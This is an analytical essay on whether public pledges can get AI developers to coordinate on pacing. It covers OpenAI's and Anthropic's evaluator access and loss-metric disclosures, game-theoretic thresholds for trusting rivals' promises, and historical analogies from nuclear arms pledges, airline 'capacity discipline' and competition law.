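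However, OpenAI chose which run METR would examine. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. Assessors working on these terms may learn a great deal about whether OpenAI's models are safe, but they are less able than an evaluator with free access to the company to notice if it has quietly sped up work elsewhere.

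### Publishing how good the models are

A company can also show its restraint, or lack of it, by publishing figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which followed Amodei's essay, reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic added that it would expect these figures to change if developers coordinated on pacing. If it later said that it had slowed down, outsiders could compare the new figures with the old ones, provided that somebody had verified both.

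OpenAI had promised in October to publish concrete policy proposals for pacing "soon". It wanted to combine collective action among companies with government measures to "shift incentives" and help with monitoring, so it did not expect promises alone to be enough. That month Altman took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, The Information reported in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* (2026). The Information expected OpenAI to have difficulty getting all the leading developers to agree.

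Pachocki proposed a common measure on November 22. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its perplexity reflects how much probability it gave to the pieces that actually came next. If a test text has N pieces and the model gave them probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. Lower figures are better for both. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

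Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI published its own scores, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the latest models. These must be losses rather than perplexities, since perplexity can never be below 1. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the probability its models typically give to the correct piece of text has risen from about 37% to more than 45%. Over this seemingly small change, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level hacking and then to results on open mathematical problems.

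Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. Developers would also agree on ways to test models and to check one another's safety claims. He did not say where the first limit should be.

Unlike a pledge alone, publishing the scores carried a competitive risk. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that OpenAI hesitated because the scores give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. A company trying to hide that it was ahead or behind would have had a strong reason to keep the scores private.

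### The proposal of November 30 and Anthropic's reply

Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the company's most far-reaching statement on restraint. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may be relative to people. Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

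This pledge is unbonded and vague. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman set no first limit, name nobody to check compliance and attach no consequence to a breach. They would like to limit the race without ending it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they defend competition, which they believe drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

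OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary so that cautious labs do not fall behind. Yet Stanciuc notes that both Altman and Pachocki have said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI would maintain some minimum level of safety regardless and slow down further only if others did too. But the company has not said how much it would do regardless and how much depends on its rivals. If it did, rivals could see what their own restraint could gain them.

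Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thanks Pachocki for the data and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He writes that he is eager to collaborate on shared measures, but warns that using loss as the basis for a limit has drawbacks that a full system of pacing would have to make up for.

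A model's loss measures how well it predicts text, which it learns to do during pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant, and the loss does not reflect those gains. A developer that pledged only to keep loss above a set level could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, and keep racing its rivals, without breaking the pledge.

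A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes also doubts that perplexity is quite the right measure for pacing, but prefers it to computing power. Developers have sped up their research largely by getting more out of the same computers. A limit on computing power would miss that progress, while a limit on perplexity would apply however a developer achieved a low loss.

By early December the two companies had begun to match each other's disclosures. Anthropic let evaluators in first, and OpenAI partly followed about two months after Altman's promise. OpenAI published its loss figures first, and Anthropic followed twelve days later. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind", so OpenAI's disclosure clearly helped to prompt Anthropic's. It is less clear that Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators influenced OpenAI, which attributed its own agreements to the White House Accord and was under pressure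 after several accidents. Neither case involved a company slowing its training in exchange for a rival's promise to do the same.

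## How far the evidence on messages applies to AI developers

The most encouraging evidence that pledges could coordinate AI developers comes from an experiment in Barcelona, where students kept 94% of their promises to cooperate. Each student faced one partner, chose between two clearly defined actions and had less than a dollar at stake in any round. AI developers differ on all of these points, and most of the differences should make their pledges less reliable. But developers also deal with each other for years, which could outweigh several of these differences.

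### Plans already under way

Those students wrote their messages before they chose an action. Announcements were much less reliable when students had to act first, and Charness remarks that this order may be more realistic in some markets. AI development looks like one of them, because developers order chips and sign data-centre contracts well ahead of time, and a training run may be months old when a chief executive pledges restraint.

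These commitments can also change the payoffs. If a developer that holds back still has to pay for idle computers, this might lower its payoff by k points. In Aumann's stag hunt, restraint is then worth 9p − k, where p is the probability that the rival restrains. Racing is still worth 7 + p, so restraint is the better choice only if p is above (7 + k)/8. If k is half a point, this threshold rises from 87.5% to about 94%. If k is between 1 and 2, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no promise from the rival can make restraint the better choice.

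But developers can change course more easily than the students could. When OpenAI abandoned a training run in September 2026, it was so short of computing power that it could have put any freed computers to paying use. For a company in that position, k may be small. A pledge about a training run that has not started is also closer to the Barcelona design that worked than a pledge about one already under way.

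### When one racing rival can spoil restraint

Each student in Barcelona had to trust one person, but Anthropic has at least four large American rivals (OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI), as well as the Chinese developers.

Suppose restraint fails if even one rival races. A developer that holds back gets 9 if all its rivals do too, and 0 if any of them races. A developer that races gets 8 if all its rivals hold back, and 7 otherwise. Holding back is then the better choice only if the developer is more than 87.5% sure that every rival will do the same. If each rival independently keeps its word with probability 0.94, the chance that all of them do falls quickly as the number of rivals grows.

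| Rivals | Chance that all keep their word | Value of restraint | Value of racing | Reliability needed from each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 8.46 | 7.94 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.95 | 7.88 | 93.5% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 7.48 | 7.83 | 95.6% |
| 5 | 0.73 | 6.61 | 7.73 | 97.4% |

Restraint is barely worth the risk with two rivals and not worth it with three. If each rival kept its word 89% of the time, the rate Charness found with Aumann's exact payoffs, restraint would not be worth the risk even with two, because the chance that both kept their word would be only 79%.

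The assumption of independence is probably wrong. Developers follow the same research and face the same investors, so one event could lead several of them to break their pledges together. That makes it more likely that either all of them comply or many fail. With five rivals that are each 94% reliable, the chance that all comply could range from 70%, if no two ever failed at once, to 94%, if they always failed together.

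The assumption that a single defector ends restraint matters even more. If restraint could survive one defection among five rivals, a developer would need only four of them to keep their word, and the chance that at least four would is 97%. A developer that is far behind could perhaps race for a while without threatening anyone, but one near the front could not. A pledge among the few leading companies might therefore hold without the rest of the industry, if the others could not catch up quickly.

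### What rivals can see, and what they were promised

The students found out after every round whether their partner had cooperated. But developers can keep new models inside the company for months, so a rival may not learn of a broken pledge until it has fallen behind, or may never learn of it.

Secrecy also weakens the motive to keep a promise. If a developer loses c points of goodwill when it is caught breaking its pledge, and the chance of being caught is d, it will keep the pledge only if it believes the probability that its rival will do the same is at least (7 − dc)/8. With c at 3 points, this threshold is 50% if detection is certain, but 75% if outsiders would notice only one breach in three.

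Students promised to choose A or B, which nobody could misunderstand. Amodei's promise to pace development is much vaguer, so a company could keep it as the company understands it and still appear to its rivals to be racing. If rivals misread one kept promise in ten this way, a reliability of 94% would look to them like about 85%, which is below the threshold even with a single rival.

More companies will sign a vague pledge than a specific one, which makes vague pledges useful for showing general goodwill. But a rival deciding whether to delay a training run needs to know what it would get in return.

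### Years of dealing with the same rivals

Charness expected reputation to make coordination easier outside the laboratory than in it. A simple extension of the stag hunt gives an idea of how much easier. Suppose the two developers play repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ of another one. A developer can restrain in the first round, carry on if its rival restrained too, and race ever after if it did not. Assume that the rival either follows the same plan, with probability p, or always races. Starting with restraint is then the better choice if

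p ≥ 7(1 − δ) / (8 − 6δ)

A developer that wrongly trusts its rival loses 7 points once, while one that rightly trusts its rival gains 1 point immediately and 2 more in every later round. With only one round, trusting is worthwhile only if the developer is more than 87.5% confident that its rival will show restraint. This threshold falls to 70% if the developers expect two rounds on average, 44% with five and 27% with ten.

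Repeated interaction could therefore offset the difficulty of coordinating a larger group. If five rivals each keep their word 94% of the time, all five will do so with probability 73%. That is far too low to support restraint in a single encounter, but it is enough if the developers expect two rounds or more. Fudenberg and Koh's model relies on the same threat of later racing.

The calculation assumes that developers discover each round's breaches before the next round begins, and that a developer can recover from being cheated once. Many people in the industry doubt the second assumption. If AI systems soon begin to improve themselves rapidly, a developer that holds back for one round while its rival races might never catch up. Developers that believe this are in something close to a one-round game.

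### When restraint suits the side that proposes it

In Agranov's online experiment, cooperation fell sharply when only one player gained from it. Developers are also in unequal positions, and a pledge arouses suspicion if holding back would mostly benefit the company making the pledge.

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev faced this suspicion in 1985, when he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons from August 6 and would extend the halt beyond the end of the year if the United States stopped too. The Soviet Union kept to its moratorium for 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) uses archives, diaries and memoirs to examine why this pledge and two others had the effects they did.

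American officials had several reasons to ignore the offer. The United States was modernising its nuclear forces while the Soviet programme had slowed, and some officials believed that the Soviets had rushed through unusually many tests just beforehand. President Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would stop the United States from catching up. His officials also remembered that the earlier Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had begun a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later.

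An AI company that proposed a pause just after finishing its strongest model would invite the same reply. Bidgood and Revill suggest that a state's offer is more likely to get a response when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation. AI developers train and release models on different schedules, so they may rarely be at a similar stage. A pledge to stop at a given level of capability would depend less on timing than a pledge to stop on a given date, although it would still favour whichever company reached that level first.

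### Larger stakes and larger organisations

Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the threshold belief at 87.5%, so high stakes do not by themselves make trust harder. But a person's dislike of lying may not grow with the stakes. A dislike worth 3 points, which lowers the threshold to 50% in the original game, lowers it only to 84% if all the payoffs are ten times as large. The students' reluctance to break a promise worth a few cents is therefore poor evidence about executives with billions of dollars at stake. A company's reputation is a better reason to trust it, because the damage from breaking a promise may grow with the promise's importance.

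The students who made promises were also the ones who had to keep them. In a company, a chief executive makes the pledge, thousands of employees have to act on it, and a later board or chief executive can withdraw it. But a company would find it harder than a student to cheat secretly. A large training run involves many people, and some of the employees who have petitioned for a slower pace might report a breach. None of the experiments had organisations as players, so it is hard to say which effect is stronger.

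### The nuclear pledges of 1991 and 1992

Six years after Gorbachev's moratorium, the same two governments exchanged unenforced promises with much more success. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched theatre nuclear weapons, remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines, and cancel several missile programmes. (Theatre and tactical weapons are meant for regional wars or the battlefield.) Bush asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps but planned to proceed even if it didn't. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced comparable cuts and added steps of his own, including a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bush and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further measures in January 1992.

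These promises were politically but not legally binding, and neither side could verify the other's compliance. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, they still led the two countries to withdraw perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, the deepest reduction in nuclear arsenals so far.

However, both governments had reasons to make cuts whatever the other did. An attempted coup in Moscow that August had made Washington worry about who controlled Soviet weapons. The US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser privately called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". Both countries had largely finished modernising their forces and were short of money. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles.

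A side that disarmed alone would therefore have lost little. This corresponds to a low threshold belief in the stag hunt, like the 1/11 in Charness's example where the lone cooperator gets 6.9 points instead of 0. A promise can easily succeed when the listener needs so little persuading. AI developers are closer to the position of the United States in 1985, since they are building systems they expect to be very valuable.

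The way Bush made the offer may have helped. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev that morning, and Bush telephoned him before speaking on television. In 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan only a day before going public, and American officials dismissed the offer as grandstanding. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to discuss such steps privately first, but they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the personal contact from the effects of warmer relations or the size of the cuts in 1991.

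Officials on both sides narrowed what their leaders might have offered. The Soviet defence minister, a former air force officer, rejected a proposal to give up all nuclear bombers. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* describes how civilians at the Pentagon insisted on keeping many of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage. The United States did not decide to retire those warheads until 2010. An AI developer's chief executive who pledges restraint may meet similar resistance from managers whose projects would be delayed.

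The pledges quickly produced large cuts, but outsiders still can't tell how fully Russia kept its side. Moscow has released little information to support its claims, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. The US State Department once told the magazine Arms Control Today that Russia had "for the most part" been carrying out its pledges. By 2020, American officials had concluded in a report quoted by The Washington Times (2020) that Russia "no longer feels bound" by its promise to eliminate nuclear warheads for its ground forces.

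### Airlines and "capacity discipline"

Airlines are a closer parallel to AI developers because they are competing companies and each gains when its rivals hold back. On quarterly earnings calls with investors, executives of the US legacy carriers (the older full-service airlines) often talked about "capacity discipline", meaning restraint in adding seats.

In *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022) investigated an allegation that the airlines used this talk to coordinate. They analysed the text of the calls to record which airlines had discussed capacity discipline and when, and compared this with the number of seats offered in each market. Airlines offered about 2% fewer seats when every legacy carrier in a market had discussed the idea. Seat numbers did not fall in this way when only one carrier discussed it,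 or when one carrier stayed silent.

This pattern is hard to explain if each airline was simply telling investors about cuts it would have made anyway, because seats should then also have fallen when only one airline spoke. Agranov's participants behaved similarly, cooperating after two-way messages only if both players had announced cooperation. If AI pledges work the same way, a single silent company could keep them from having any effect.

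Aryal and colleagues do not claim that the talk caused the cuts. Airlines may all mention discipline when they share some other reason to offer fewer seats. The result also depends on the definition of a market, since Aryal and colleagues found no clear reduction when they used pairs of cities instead of pairs of airports.

Even if the talk did cause the cuts, airlines have advantages that AI developers lack. They publish their timetables, so rivals soon find out if one adds flights. They also compete on many routes year after year, and an airline can test its rivals' intentions at little risk by holding back on a few of them. This may explain how a phrase as vague as "capacity discipline" could have had an effect, since airlines could soon check what their rivals did. An AI developer that delays a major model takes a much larger risk and waits longer to learn whether its rivals have done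 the same.

The effect was also small. If pledges slowed AI development by 2%, a model that would have taken a year to build would take about a week longer, whereas Amodei hoped for an extra year or two.

### What competition law leaves developers free to say

Airlines harm passengers when they jointly limit the number of seats, which is why competition law restricts such coordination. The same law applies to AI developers, even though their restraint might benefit the public.

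In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether it had benefits. They could treat an agreement to train smaller models or release them later the same way, and a concern for safety might not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. Private talks about the pace of development are risky even if nobody signs anything, because a court may infer an agreement from what the companies do afterwards.

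A public pledge is much safer legally than an agreement between rivals, because a company that announces its own plans has not agreed to anything. But a conditional pledge still carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had signalled on an earnings call that the company would end a price war if its only rival did the same. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, although it did not allege that the rival had accepted. A promise to slow down if other AI developers do so has the same form, even if its purpose is very different.

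Aryal and colleagues point out that disclosure rules, by contrast, encourage companies to be open with investors, and that competitors also hear what companies tell investors.

Competition law therefore makes it hard for developers to use some of the most useful kinds of communication. Bush could explain his plan to Gorbachev before announcing it, and players in some experiments could chat freely and answer each other's doubts. Chief executives who tried to agree on a pace of development in this way would take a legal risk. Public statements are safer, but executives also write them for employees, investors and regulators, so a rival has to guess how much of the message is meant for it.

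A company can strengthen its own safeguards without permission, but a joint limit on the pace of development is more likely to need a government waiver of the kind Amodei has proposed. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the established companies and their profits. A waiver that covered only safety measures, with officials present at the talks, would partly answer that objection, though the agreed measures might still favor the companies that wrote them over newcomers.

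### Whether pledges help or harm

Supporters of pledges can argue that some developers race only because they think everyone else will. A company that publicly says it would rather slow down tells its rivals that they may be wrong. Aumann's objection has less force against undecided companies. Like the students in Barcelona, an undecided developer might become more willing to hold back after saying it will, especially if it expects others to believe it.

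A pledge also gives outsiders a standard to judge a company by. Altman promised to give evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic, so when OpenAI later offered less, Mowshowitz could point to the gap. Companies can rewrite their standards, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, but critics can still compare the old text with the new one and ask for an explanation.

Keeping a promise of restraint can have value even if the other side does not reciprocate. Gorbachev's moratorium did not stop American tests, but Bidgood and Revill cite historians who think that his persistence began to reduce Western distrust. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union ratified two older treaties limiting nuclear tests. This took 19 months of costly restraint, however, and the announcement alone had persuaded few people in Washington. Other offers have gone unanswered. In September 2025 Russia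 proposed to keep to the main limits of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, for a year after it expired, without verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea but apparently did not respond before the treaty lapsed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

The main argument against pledges is that a developer might believe a false one. Suppose a pledge raises a developer's confidence in its rival's restraint from 60% to 90%, and the developer switches from racing to restraint. With Aumann's payoffs, the developer gains an average of 0.2 points by switching if 90% is the right figure, but loses an average of 2.2 points if the true figure is still 60%. To break even, it would have to be right about the 90% figure at least eleven times out of twelve.

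The biological weapons treaty of 1972 is a warning that a rival may secretly break its promise. President Nixon had renounced such weapons for the United States in 1969, and his government publicly tried to show that it was destroying its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. The United States lost less than it might have, because its officials had already decided that the weapons had little military value. An AI company that gave up its lead because it believed a false promise would lose something it valued.

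Leading developers seem unlikely to trust each other too readily, since none has yet slowed down in return for a promise. Legislators and the public may be easier to persuade. If they take a pledge as a sign that companies have the problem under control, they may delay rules that would have bound every developer, including those that pledged nothing. Amodei's essay partly answers this worry because it calls for legislation as well as voluntary steps. Other companies' pledges carry more of this risk if the companies do not also call for legislation, or if they oppose laws that would make their promises binding.
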